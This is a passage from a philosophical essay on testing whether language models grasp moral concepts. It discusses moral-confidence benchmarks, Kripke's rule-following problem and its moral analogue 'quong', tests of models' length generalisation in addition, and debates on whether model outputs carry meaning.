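The majority standard measures whether a model can tell which side most people take, and it penalizes doubt even where people are almost evenly divided. The full-spread standard measures whether a model can predict how people divide. We would expect Hare's "inverted commas" speaker, who uses "wrong" to report what people call wrong, to score perfectly on it. An early opponent of slavery in a slaveholding society would have done badly on both standards despite understanding "wrong" at least as well as their neighbors.

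We could test models only on cases that almost nobody disputes, where both standards agree and the majority is presumably right. This would identify models that doubt the obvious or are confidently wrong about it, but we still wouldn't know how sure a model should be about a disputed case like the wedding.

### From wavering to firmness

MoralChoice, by Scherrer and colleagues, was the first large survey of models' moral confidence. It contains 687 clear scenarios, such as whether to slow down for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones, including the case of the dying mother. Most of the 28 models tested were firm on the clear scenarios and uncertain on the ambiguous ones, as we would expect on the second view. But when a model gave no usable answer to some form of a question, the researchers recorded an even split, so some of the apparent uncertainty may have been refusal. The smallest models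 were uncertain even on clear scenarios, for different reasons. OpenAI's answered confidently under each form of a question but gave conflicting answers across forms, while Google's and BigScience's were uncertain under every form.

A few models, including GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and Google's PaLM 2, were also firm on the ambiguous scenarios. They typically split their answers about 80 to 20, and they largely agreed with one another. All three refused to help the mother die. Scherrer and colleagues suspected that training on human preferences had given these models leanings that carried over to cases without a clear answer. The models were also among the largest, so the survey could not separate the effect of that training from that of size.

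These results are now mainly of historical interest, because later models are firmer. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* gave 302 of the ambiguous dilemmas to 22 models. In the typical dilemma, 19 of them leaned against the action that breaks a moral rule, and newer releases from most developers chose it less than a quarter of the time. This firmness nearly always favors the rule, so it looks more like a general policy of not recommending rule-breaking than a separate judgment that each case is clear. The researchers also compared models with 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, classing responses as for breaking the rule, against it or divided. GPT-4o-mini matched the human class on 65 percent of these dilemmas, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 50 percent.

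A model can also be firm by giving extreme ratings or by giving the same rating consistently. Wang and Koch had eight models rate 78 dilemmas from 1 (strongly prefer one option) to 7 (strongly prefer the other). The most frequent answer from GPT-5.4 and from Qwen-3.7-Max was a 1 or a 7 on more than 60 percent of the dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated its most frequent answer about 98 percent of the time, but across dilemmas those answers were spread evenly over the seven points. A model that answers 4 every time is consistently undecided, which may be the right response to a balanced dilemma. A test that offers only two options would hide this.

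### Are models more extreme than people?

Several researchers report that models exaggerate human preferences. MINT's review *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a test of 52 models on dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. The test measured how much a feature of a group changes its chance of being spared, where 1 means the feature always decides the outcome. GPT-4 scored above 0.9, while people scored around 0.6. *Agentic Large Language Models* likewise describes larger models' preferences as almost deterministic and human answers as more graded.

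However, the human figure describes a population. If 80 percent of people always save the larger group and 20 percent always save the smaller one, the population scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, even though every person in it is completely firm. A model that scores 0.9 would be more extreme than the population but no more extreme than any person in it. To show that models are too sure, researchers would have to give the same people the same dilemmas several times, or ask each person how confident they are.

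The population figure is still relevant, because if thoughtful people are nearly evenly divided, each of them has some reason to be less sure, and a model that has read both sides has the same reason. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026), ten models' rankings all favored the same option in each of ten selected comparisons. People agreed with the models 91 percent of the time on five of these and 62 percent on the other five. The models' opinions probably aren't independent, since developers train them on much the same text and in similar ways. Rankings also don't show how strongly a model prefers an option, so these preferences might have been slight.

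Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared models' moral verdicts with the full spread of human opinion. They took posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, rewrote them, and kept only those that GPT-4o-mini never recognized as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human verdicts, about 32 each. Every model judged each dilemma as many times as people had. They then measured the difference between the share of people's verdicts that were "acceptable" and the share of the model's that were.

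The gap averaged between 0.23 and 0.25 for the three OpenAI models and up to 0.34 for others. It was small where people agreed and reached about 0.34 for the OpenAI models where people were most divided. In those cases the models often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable".

The dilemmas were spread evenly from 50 to 100 percent agreement, so a respondent who always gave the majority's verdict would have an average gap of about 0.25, as would one who divided evenly on every dilemma. On average, the best single models matched the spread of opinion about as well as either strategy, though they were much closer to people on the clear cases than a respondent who always divided evenly would be.

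The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Their ten most common values made up 81.6 percent of the values they mentioned, while people's ten most common made up 35.2 percent. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3 percent of the models' mentions and 5.5 percent of people's. Part of this difference may again come from comparing a crowd with an individual, since 32 commenters will raise more concerns than one commenter asked 32 times.

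For each answer, Russo and colleagues then told the model to emphasize a new set of values, drawn from those that people had mentioned on similar topics. This reduced the average gap to 0.08, from 0.22 for a mixed panel of models. On the most divided dilemmas the gap fell from 0.31 to 0.05, but splitting the answers evenly would do as well there. The overall figure is more impressive, since neither simple strategy could reach it. It suggests that the models can represent many sides of a dilemma, and that they are usually firm partly because they always answer from the same perspective.

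### Training a model to be decisive

*Consistency Is Not Validity* reports a Google DeepMind experiment that tested whether arguing well leads to judging well. The researchers trained a small version of Gemma 4 on 156 dilemmas from classic novels such as *Les Misérables*. A logic program had checked that in each dilemma a person could fulfill either of two duties but not both. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from the standpoint of an assigned moral theory. It then judged which argument in every pair was better, seeing each pair in both orders. Arguments that won more comparisons earned a higher reward.

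The model's judgments were reasonable to begin with. On 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated, it chose the argument people preferred 93 percent of the time when their preference was strong and 55 percent of the time when it was weak. These figures count only pairs for which the order of the arguments did not change the model's choice.

Training made the model write shorter sentences, use "must" and "should" much more often, and use words such as "because" and "though" less often. The researchers then gave it tasks it had not trained on. They also showed the untrained model four carefully chosen examples of decisive answers.

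| | Before training | After training | Four examples, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips when the options swap places (ambiguous MoralChoice cases) | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Gives indirect, hedged advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story, from either side | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable from five | 56.5% | 53.4% | not tested |

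The model became more decisive, but its judgments did not improve. It still sided with the storyteller in nearly half the cases, accepted the user's framing slightly more often and did slightly worse on the fables. The researchers call it "decisive but pliable", which is fair, though most of the pliability was there from the start. They suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict may rely on the most readily available premise, which is usually the user's.

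Two variations, one with invented dilemmas and one that also trained the model's private reasoning, gave similar overall results, though both sided with the storyteller somewhat more often than the main version. The new consistency didn't extend to every task. When the trained model compared arguments, swapping their order changed its preference in 38.5 percent of pairs, up from 29.9 percent before training. These results come from one small model and a single run of each version. The model also scored its own hedging and framing, though a larger model confirmed the direction of both changes.

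### What trained confidence says about grasp

If two passes through 156 training dilemmas, or four examples, can make a model far more decisive without improving its judgment, then its general level of confidence is weak evidence of whether it grasps "wrong". A model with the concept and one without it could both learn to sound sure. Libert and colleagues' decisiveness measure therefore needs the other measures they combine with it.

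Hedging is no better evidence of a grasp of moral concepts than firm verdicts are. A developer could train a model to add "reasonable people disagree" to every answer, including answers about torture for fun. In the DeepMind experiment, most of the hedges disappeared while the model did no better on the fables. The model probably hadn't resolved its doubts, so either many of the hedges had never expressed doubt, or the doubt remained and the model had stopped mentioning it.

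Confidence that comes from training may still be evidence of grasp. Parents teach children to be firm about hitting and tactful about religion, and lawyers learn to sound certain, but we don't conclude that these children and lawyers have no real view of the cases. The test is whether the judge's confidence differs between cases in a way that a change of tone would not produce.

The DeepMind experiment provides a little evidence of this kind. After training, the model recognized ambiguity in 19.1 percent of the ambiguous scenarios, up from 16.0 percent. Of the 587 clear scenarios it judged, it called 3 irresolvable, down from 5. So the model still distinguished between the two kinds of case despite its decisiveness, although it treated most of the ambiguous ones as having an answer. The four examples weakened this distinction more, since the model then called 32 clear scenarios irresolvable.

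A tester could extend the Dana case by removing one source of doubt at a time. If the story adds that the resident asked her to lock the door because he sleepwalks and is afraid of the stairs, a model that gave an uncertain verdict should now answer with fair confidence that she did nothing wrong. If it adds only that the door was green, the verdict should stay uncertain. More facts about the resident who wanted to die may settle whether he was thinking clearly, but they shouldn't remove the moral disagreement. Before adding anything, the tester could also ask the model what further information it needs to reach a verdict. A model that has merely learned to hedge may ask the obvious question, whether the resident wanted the door locked, and then give an equally uncertain verdict after receiving the answer.

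## Can any finite set of answers settle which concept a model has?

Each test so far has compared a moral concept with a particular rival, such as "against the rules", using cases where only one of the two applies. But a tester can ask only a finite number of questions, and there will always be other rivals that would lead to the same answers as "wrong". In a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, the philosopher Saul Kripke used a problem of this kind to argue for the stranger conclusion that there may be no fact about what anyone means by any word.

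### Plus and quus

Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A skeptic then suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, *quus*:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise.

Every sum you have ever done fits quus as well as plus. If you meant quus, the answer consistent with your past meaning is 5. The number 57 is only an example, since everyone has some limit beyond which they have never added.

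If you say you learned a general rule, such as counting two heaps together, the skeptic can ask what you meant by "count", since you have counted only finitely many heaps. A milder version of this difficulty arises when developers give a model written principles. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that general principles must be interpreted before they yield verdicts on particular cases.

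Kripke's skeptic claims that finite use does not reveal which rule a person follows, and further that no fact determines that the person follows one rule rather than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains the argument for the second claim. The skeptic grants you a perfect memory and access to every fact about your mind and behavior. If you still can't cite a fact that rules out quus, the skeptic concludes that there isn't one. Kripke calls the result, that nobody means anything, "insane and intolerable".

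If only the claim about evidence is true, a model may have a definite concept that the tester fails to identify. If the claim about facts is also true, neither models nor people have a definite concept to identify.

*The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics* (Tanswell and Berg, 2025) relies only on the claim about evidence. A model learns from finitely many examples, so its concept may differ from ours in cases we haven't checked. In the paper's most extreme example, 2 + 2 is 4 except on the 1,389th line of a proof, where it is 5. So even a question the model has already answered correctly is a new test when it appears in a new setting.

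### A moral counterpart of quus

Let T be the set of cases in a finished moral test. We can define a concept, *quong*, that matches "wrong" on all of them:

- If a case is in T, it is quong when it is wrong.
- If a case is not in T, it is quong when raters would disapprove of it.

Suppose the manager of a charity moves money meant for flood victims into a friend's company, through accounts so tangled that raters who read them would miss the theft and approve. If this case is not in T, the theft is wrong but not quong. A model with the concept *quong* would have passed the whole test but would excuse the theft.

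Adding the charity case to the test would rule out this version of quong, but not a version that agrees with "wrong" on that case and differs from it on another. Suppose there were only 1,000 possible cases and the tester had asked about 100. There would be 2⁹⁰⁰ ways to assign "yes" or "no" to the rest, and each is a possible concept that fits every answer so far. One more question would rule out half of these and leave 2⁸⁹⁹. If the number of possible cases has no limit, infinitely many concepts will still fit the answers after any finite number of questions.

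Passing the test is also no evidence for "wrong" over quong, since both predict the same answers. Any reason to dismiss quong must therefore come from outside the test. We have a good reason to dismiss most rivals, because nothing in training would produce a concept with exceptions for whichever cases a tester later chose. But a close relative of quong is more plausible. A model might judge familiar kinds of cases by the features that make them wrong, and unfamiliar ones by predicted approval. Training on ratings could produce such a model, and a test made up of familiar cases would not reveal this. *Concept Extrapolation* (2023) describes the general problem that training data from a narrow context are not enough to determine how a concept should extend to a wider one.

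### Dispositions, and the trouble with mistakes

The most widely discussed reply to Kripke is that what you mean depends on what you are *disposed* to say, including about sums you have never done. You were disposed to answer 125, so you meant plus. This reply seems promising for models because their weights, the numbers adjusted in training, stay fixed while people use them, which makes their dispositions unusually definite.

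One problem is that a person's dispositions are finite, since some numbers are so long that the person would die before finishing reading them. Simon Blackburn answers that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though it would decay before anyone could get it there. Paul Boghossian objects that the glass would still be an ordinary glass on Alpha Centauri, whereas a person who could add such long numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. Models have a similar limit because each can take in only so much text at once. This probably matters less for morality than for arithmetic, because a few pages can describe most moral cases.

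Mistakes are a bigger problem. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry and so answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We want to say that Smith means plus and has made a mistake. But if Smith's dispositions determine what Smith means, then Smith means some other function and has computed it correctly. Similarly, Gemma-3-4B was far more likely to call conduct wrong after reading an unpleasant story. If all its dispositions count, the story's effect is part of its concept, so it made no mistake, and no model could ever misapply a concept.

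Jared Warren proposes counting only stable dispositions under normal conditions, such as being sober and rested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that someone who meant quus but kept giving the ordinary sum by mistake could have those same dispositions. To exclude that person, Warren would have to define normal conditions as those in which people mean plus, which assumes what the proposal was supposed to explain.

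The reply applies to both people and models, but it is harder to apply to models because nobody knows what their normal conditions are. A model can run with reasoning on or off, with more or less randomness, and under many different instructions, and its moral verdicts can vary with all of these.

Kripke also objects that your dispositions show only what you *would* answer, while what you mean determines what you *should* answer. Philosophers disagree about whether meaning involves a "should" of this kind.

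### Correction by other people

In the solution he offers on Wittgenstein's behalf, Kripke gives up the search for a fact about the individual. We can say that Jones means addition as long as Jones's answers agree with the community's often enough and the mistakes aren't bizarre. By this standard, Smith, who is recognizably trying to add, can also mean addition.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) applies this idea to machines, arguing that a machine can match the pattern of addition without following the rule, because following a rule requires a place in a shared practice where others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, point out that a speaker is judged against a continuing practice, while a model under test is judged only against a benchmark, "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases".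 Nunes and Antunes (2024), in *Machines of Meaning*, are more hopeful. They think symbols become meaningful to an agent by its interacting with others who use them and experiencing the situations where they matter, and that a machine could do both.

So this reply does treat models and people differently, though perhaps only in degree. Users often correct chatbots, and developers can use these corrections to train the next version. But the weights don't change during a conversation, so unless some software stores the correction, the model won't have it in the next conversation. A child who learns that it is unfair to change the rules halfway through a game may remember it later.

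The reply also works less well for "wrong" than for "plus". When raters mark down a model for excusing an act, they are expressing disapproval of that act, so every correction fits "what raters would disapprove of" as well as it fits "wrong". However many corrections the raters make, the model can learn the difference only from people who can show that the raters were mistaken, such as the flood victims who never got their money.

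### Simplicity and naturalness

Many people at first find quus a silly thing to mean, and David Lewis thought they were right. Adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, while quadding means doing something different, so quus is "worse by a disjunction". On Lewis's view, some properties are objectively more natural than others, and when several fit a person's use of a word equally well, the word refers to the most natural one.

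Boghossian doubts that a single notion of naturalness could cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. Kripke and Crispin Wright object to appeals to simplicity, arguing that you know what you mean by "plus" without inferring it as the simplest explanation of your past sums. That may be a good objection to simplicity as an account of self-knowledge, but a tester can set it aside, because a tester has to infer what a model means anyway.

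Naturalness rules out quong, which has the same kind of disjunction as quus. It doesn't clearly rule out "what raters would disapprove of", which has no disjunction and may be the simpler concept if wrongness depends in complicated ways on harm, consent, promises and fairness. Some moral realists reply that wrongness is so natural a property that the word "wrong" refers to it even when people apply the word badly, but a utilitarian and a Kantian would disagree about which property that is. Tests can refute "what raters would disapprove of" by using cases where raters are clearly mistaken. Simplicity therefore complements testing by counting against the contrived rivals that tests can't rule out.

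Lewis's rule is the same for every thinker, but simplicity is a less reliable guide to what a model has probably learned than to what a person has. Tanswell and Berg note that people share a similar biology and culture, and that long experience shows they rarely pick up deviant concepts and are easy to correct when they do. We have no comparable experience with models. According to *You Are What You Eat* (2025), how a model behaves on new cases depends on internal structures shaped by its training data, and what is simple for those structures may not be simple for us. Barman and colleagues cite evidence that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" instead of one general method, which is closer to quus than most people's way of adding is.

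But Tanswell and Berg go too far when they compare models to an alien intelligence completely removed from human experience. Models learned from text by people who already had these concepts, so they should be more likely than a real alien to have ordinary concepts. Also, much of the evidence for erratic behavior that Tanswell and Berg discuss comes from GPT-4, a 2023 model.

### Primitive facts, and Bealer's solution

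Some philosophers reply that meaning plus is a basic state that we cannot explain in other terms. Kripke calls this reply desperate, since it leaves the state mysterious. Its defenders answer that Kripke never shows that meaning must be explainable in other terms. They may be right, and their view allows both people and models to be in such a state. But it gives a tester no way to tell a model that means "wrong" from one that means quong.

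Bealer claims that his analysis of full possession "promises to provide the basis for a solution" to the rule-following problem. He thinks that intuition drives rule-following. Under his completeness condition, people who understand the question "What is 1000 + 2?" and are thinking well enough must have intuitions about it. Under his correctness condition, those intuitions lead to the correct answer after any necessary reflection. So anyone who fully has the concept of addition could settle on 125 as the answer to 68 + 57.

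This account handles mistakes better than dispositions do, because Smith would start carrying digits if he paid more attention. It also handles very long numbers, because Bealer allows beings with better minds, in the same epistemic situation, to stand in for us. But the skeptic can imagine two such beings who start from your exact history, one of whom settles on 125 and the other on 5. Bealer's conditions count only the one who still understands the question as you do. That assumes there is already a fact about how you understand it, which is what the skeptic denies. Bealer openly starts from realism about thoughts and their contents, and readers who share that starting point get a good account of why slips don't change what a person means, but other readers get no new reason to believe that people mean plus.

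The conditions are the same for models and people, but only something that has intuitions can meet them. If nothing ever seems true to a model, it does not fully possess the concept "wrong" in Bealer's sense, no matter how it answers.

None of these replies is generally accepted. But if they all fail, people have no definite concepts either, so Kripke's claim about facts is no reason to doubt models in particular. A tester should be concerned with the claim about evidence instead. That claim still allows some evidence to be better than other evidence, and simplicity and background knowledge can favor one concept over another even when the answers fit both equally well.

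### What can a tester do with a model but not with a person?

A tester can run a model on millions of cases and restart it from the same state each time, so that no answer affects the next. This rules out far more rival concepts than any interview could, but it still covers very little of what the model could be asked. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could be given 100,000⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁵⁰⁰ different 500-token texts. Even if only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰ were an intelligible story, there would be 10⁵⁰⁰ stories to judge.

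Researchers with access to a model's weights can also examine its internal computations. They might find that changing the model's internal estimate of how raters would react changes its verdicts on unfamiliar cases. That would be strong evidence of a deviant concept, even if every verdict the model had given so far was correct. We can't examine people's concepts nearly as directly.

Inspecting a model's weights would not satisfy Kripke's skeptic, though. Kripke considered the reply that a person might be like an adding machine, whose mechanism embodies addition. He answered that real machines are finite and can break down, and that what counts as a breakdown depends on what the designer intended. From a complete description of a model's weights, we could work out what the model computes, but not which of its verdicts are errors. We can ask a calculator's designer what it was meant to compute.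 Developers presumably intend a model's "wrong" to mean *wrong*, but they didn't build the concept in, and training may have produced a different one.

### Sums that get too long

Barman and colleagues applied Kripke's argument to evaluating models. They argue that accuracy on held-out examples, even ones that differ somewhat from the training data, does not establish that a model has learned a rule, because those examples only add to a finite set of uses. A better test keeps the rule fixed and keeps extending the range of cases. Addition suits this test well because the rule stays the same as the numbers get longer.

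They trained six fairly small models to add numbers up to a certain length, then tested them on longer ones. With ordinary training, two of the models, GPT-2 small and OPT-125M, were right only about a third of the time even on lengths they had been trained on. The table shows results for the other four, with a second set for one of them when it had extra information about digit positions.

| Model (longest numbers in training) | Familiar lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
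|---|---|---|---|
| Lucie-7B (30 digits) | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| SmolLM-135M (6 digits) | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (15 digits) | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (20 digits) | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with digit positions marked | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

A person who can add 30-digit numbers on paper can add 31-digit numbers nearly as well, so a sudden drop suggests that the models had learned something narrower than addition. But the last row suggests that they failed partly because they had trouble lining up the digits. The position markers contain no instructions for adding or carrying, yet they raised accuracy on the longest sums from zero to about a third. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't fully separate the ability to handle long numerals from the ability to add them.

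They also looked inside Llama-3.2-1B. After ordinary training, a simple program could read the last digits of the two numbers from the model's internal state with 87 and 98 percent accuracy, but it could read the last digit of their sum with only 13 percent accuracy, barely better than guessing. Extra training on numerical structure raised this to 85 percent, but the model's accuracy on sums three or four digits longer than those in training was still 0.1 percent. Finding the right information inside a model therefore does not show that the model can use it on new cases, and the same caution applies to looking for the concept "wrong" inside a model.

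Other experiments used models without this special training. To test *abstraction*, the researchers gave ten models 214 school word problems. In one, someone has 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to write the general formula, (a − b − c)d, and apply it to a second problem, about a laboratory that sells ceramic blanks. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B scored 91.6 and 90.2 percent when they solved the second problem directly, but 86.9 and 72.0 percent when they had to use their own formula.

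With much larger numbers, Qwen3-32B's score fell to 43.5 percent. Of the 191 problems for which it had written the correct formula, it applied the formula correctly to 181 with ordinary numbers but only 90 with the largest ones. Since the formulas were the same, the failures probably came more from difficult arithmetic than from a poor grasp of the formula.

To test *recursion*, the researchers gave models a procedure that adds two numbers one digit at a time and asked them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 percent of sums right with five-digit numbers and 39 percent with 35-digit numbers. If the chance of a slip were the same at every step, a model that got 90 percent right over five steps would get 0.9⁷, or 48 percent, right over 35. Most of Qwen's decline could therefore come from occasional slips, which are compatible with having the rule. Llama-3.1-70B got 82 percent right with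 five digits, so the same calculation predicts 25 percent with 35. It got none right, so a constant rate of slips can't fully explain its decline.

Correct sums were also poor evidence that a model had followed the procedure. Only 24 of Qwen's 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct record of the steps. Qwen may have added in some other way, which would show that it didn't follow its instructions but not that it couldn't add.

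The models Barman and colleagues discuss by name are well behind the strongest ones now available, so the scores are weak evidence of what the best models can do. Kripke's argument also still applies to the method, because a model that added perfectly up to 35 digits could have learned a rule that changes at 36.

### Can "wrong" be tested in this way?

Barman and colleagues chose arithmetic and geometry because the correct answer to every new case is known independently. We have no agreed procedure for determining which acts are wrong, so a tester can't check answers to longer moral cases in the same way.

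Some parts of morality come close to having a procedure. Suppose Lea lets Dev decide who may read her medical file, and lets him pass that right on to someone else. Dev passes it to Esi, Esi passes it to Farid, and so on through forty people, and the last one lets Gita read the file. In one version, every transfer is valid. In the other, the nineteenth person had already lost the right when she passed it on, and Gita knows this. It is then wrong for Gita to read the file, for the same reason it would be if the chain had only three people. A tester can make the chain as long as necessary and still know the answer.

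Long chains also help to separate "wrong" from "what raters would disapprove of". Hurried raters who saw forty permissions in a row would probably miss the broken one and approve. A model that objected only to the broken chain, at every length, would be tracking something other than their approval. But it might still be tracking what raters *would* say if they checked every link, and this test can't rule that out. A failure would also be ambiguous, since a model can lose its place in a chain just as it can drop a digit.

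A tester could also adapt the abstraction test. After the model condemns the man who read his sister's diary, the tester asks it to state in general terms what made this wrong, with letters in place of the people. The model then applies its statement to the neighbors who overhear each other's dreams, and in a separate run judges that case directly. The tester needs no answer key, because the test compares the model's two judgments with each other. But moral principles have exceptions that few people could list in advance, so a mismatch may mean only that the statement was incomplete. These tests also examine only consent and privacy, and nobody has a formula for how such considerations combine to determine whether an act is wrong.

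### Different verdicts, same concept

In the quus example, two people could have given the same answers so far and still have different concepts. Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons describe the reverse case, in which people apply "wrong" differently but mean the same thing by it. They are arguing against the view that moral words work like "water", so that "wrong" refers to whatever natural property regulates people's use of the word.

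In Horgan and Timmons's best-known thought experiment, Moral Twin Earth is a planet much like ours whose inhabitants also use "right" and "wrong" to evaluate actions, but a different natural property regulates their use of these words. Their 1996 paper, *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, gives a version with Martians. They suppose that after ideal reflection humans would all accept a theory that judges acts by their consequences, while Martians would all accept one on which some acts are wrong whatever their consequences. If "wrong" worked like "water", the two species would mean different things by their moral words and could not really disagree. Horgan and Timmons find this implausible and think humans and Martians would translate each other's moral words and argue about who was right.

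In *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, Janice Dowell (2014) grants that we have such reactions but questions whether they are evidence of anything, since they concern a language that none of us speaks. Competence in English doesn't require knowing what would fix the reference of words in every imaginable community. In *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases*, Sinhababu tries to avoid relying on disagreements between communities by describing one person who keeps a moral belief despite recognizing that it doesn't match the facts that supposedly determine its content.

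A real example from Horgan and Timmons may be enough for our purposes. Hilary Putnam and Robert Nozick disagreed deeply about whether it is wrong for governments to spend money on welfare, and more reflection seemed unlikely to resolve the disagreement. Both spoke English, so Dowell's objection doesn't apply, and hardly anyone would say they were talking about different things. A model that applies "wrong" differently from us may likewise share our concept and disagree with us about morality.

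The Martians seem to share our concept because they use their word as we use ours, to criticize each other and to decide what to do. Like Wedgwood's account, this gives a tester a reason to look at a model's choices as well as its verdicts.

People can share a concept and apply it differently, which makes a model whose verdicts follow raters' approval harder to diagnose. It might have the deviant concept "what raters would disapprove of", or it might have the concept *wrong* and trust raters too much, as a devout person may trust a priest. The charity case could help distinguish these. After the model has excused the manager, the tester tells it where the money went and that the raters, who never found out, still approve. If the model had only trusted the raters too much, it should now say that they were mistaken and that the transfer was wrong all along. If its concept was only about the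 raters' actual approval, it would have no reason to change its verdict.

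## Could a model pass every test and still lack the concepts?

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could hold any conversation without understanding a word. Its programmers write out every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that sentence and sends back the next line. After the person replies, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and it continues this way until the hour is over.

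Suppose the stored conversations cover every moral case that people could discuss in an hour. The machine answers that a man was wrong to read his sister's diary, changes its answer once we add that she asked him to, and answers sensibly about neighbors who overhear each other's dreams. It would pass any test of its answers, but it only looks them up, so any understanding behind them belongs to the programmers.

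Block's machine shows that good answers don't logically guarantee understanding, but they may still be good evidence of it in real models, because no real model could hold the machine's lookup table. There may be 10⁵⁰⁰ intelligible stories of 500 tokens, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Søgaard (2025) points out in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* that models are generally too small to memorize even their training text, so they must predict it some other way.

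This affects s, the chance that a model without grasp passes a test. Let t be the chance that such a model works from a complete table, and h the chance that it passes if it has no table. Then

s = t + (1 − t)h.

For any real model, t is 0, so s = h, and a tester can lower h by writing better questions. But a model too small to store Block's table can still memorize the answers to a published test or use shortcuts such as "condemn whatever happens to a victim", which take up very little space. Its small size therefore doesn't prove that it understands.

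Block concluded that whether a system is intelligent depends on how it produces its answers as well as what they are. Philosophers have suggested several things a model might lack no matter how well it answers.

### Does a model mean anything by "wrong"?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's sentences have no literal meaning. When Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", her intention determines whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. If she means the animal but the object in the window is a baseball bat, she has said something false, even if everyone else took her to mean the baseball bat. They think all words depend on intentions in this way, because the same marks could belong to endlessly many languages. Speakers need not be able to put these intentions into words, but they argue that models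 lack even unarticulated intentions, since training teaches them only which tokens tend to follow which. On this view, a model's "That was wrong" is like a trail an ant has accidentally left in the sand in the shape of those words. Readers supply what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call "ersatz meaning".

One reply is that models borrow meanings from the people who wrote their training text. A student who has read only one false claim about the mathematician Peano can still use the name to talk about him. Following Kripke, Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a word requires intending to use it as others do. For example, someone who names a pet aardvark "Napoleon" because they like the sound isn't using the name to talk about the emperor.

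Another reply to skeptics is that a word gets its meaning from its role in reasoning. They answer that the same pattern can occur where nothing is meant. For example, the rules for "and" also describe an electrical circuit that is on only when both its inputs are on.

Part of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case is that a model represents "bat" by the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat is in question. That is true only at the first step. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that each layer of a model updates a word's vector based on the surrounding words. The vector for "bat" can therefore differ between a sentence about caves and one about baseball. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that any vector is open to many interpretations, but so is the activity of a neuron, so this doubt would threaten human thought too.

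They also imagine a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on them would learn the same weights, whatever the words meant. But people choose words to fit the world. If "rain" meant sunshine, few people would write that they had taken an umbrella because of the rain. To change the meanings and keep the texts the same, we would also have to change the world or what people want to say about it.

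Even if a model's outputs were meaningless, it might still have concepts. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of someone who reads French sentences aloud without knowing French. We can doubt that the sentences mean anything when that person says them without doubting that the person has thoughts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models' outputs have meaning, and they also deny that models have concepts, partly because nobody has explained how a model could acquire concepts from text.

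Goldstein and Levinstein think there is good evidence that models represent things other than text. Researchers trained a small model called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A second program could then read the state of each square from the model's internal activity with an error rate of 1.7 percent. When the researchers edited that activity to represent a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the new board. Learning to predict sequences can therefore produce a representation of what the sequences are about, although the state of a board is far easier to specify than wrongness.

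### What is the model for?

Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that what a system represents depends on its function. A pure language model's function is to continue text, so it needs to represent only words. A medical chatbot's function is to find out what is wrong with a patient, so some of its internal states may have the function of representing rashes and headaches. Butlin concluded that chatbots might share our concepts but pure language models could not.

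Søgaard objects that, on this view, two identical models could differ in whether they understand. Suppose developers put a text predictor through chatbot training, but it already answers so well that the training changes nothing. Butlin would have to say that the chatbot might understand and that the original, with the same weights, does not. Butlin could accept this, because functions often depend on history. For example, a stone that happens to be shaped like a hammer doesn't have the function of driving nails.

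Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing rashes may be a good way to predict what patients and doctors write, and that training keeps internal states that reduce prediction errors. Similarly, natural selection gave toads a perceptual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects because it helped them catch flies. So a model's states could have the function of tracking the world even if the model's overall task is to predict text.

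This dispute matters less for today's leading models, which all go through chatbot training and often work as agents. But appealing to function leaves it unclear which moral concepts a model has. It is debatable whether the toad's state represents flies or merely small, dark, moving things. Similarly, if developers reward answers that graders approve of, it is debatable whether the resulting state has the function of tracking wrongness or the graders' disapproval.

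### Does anything seem wrong to a model?

Bealer's analysis of full possession relies on intuitions, in which something *seems* to be so. If things can seem a certain way only to a conscious being, then a model that isn't conscious can't fully possess the concept of wrongness. A conscious system and an unconscious one could in principle give the same answers, so no set of verdicts could settle whether a model fully possesses the concept.

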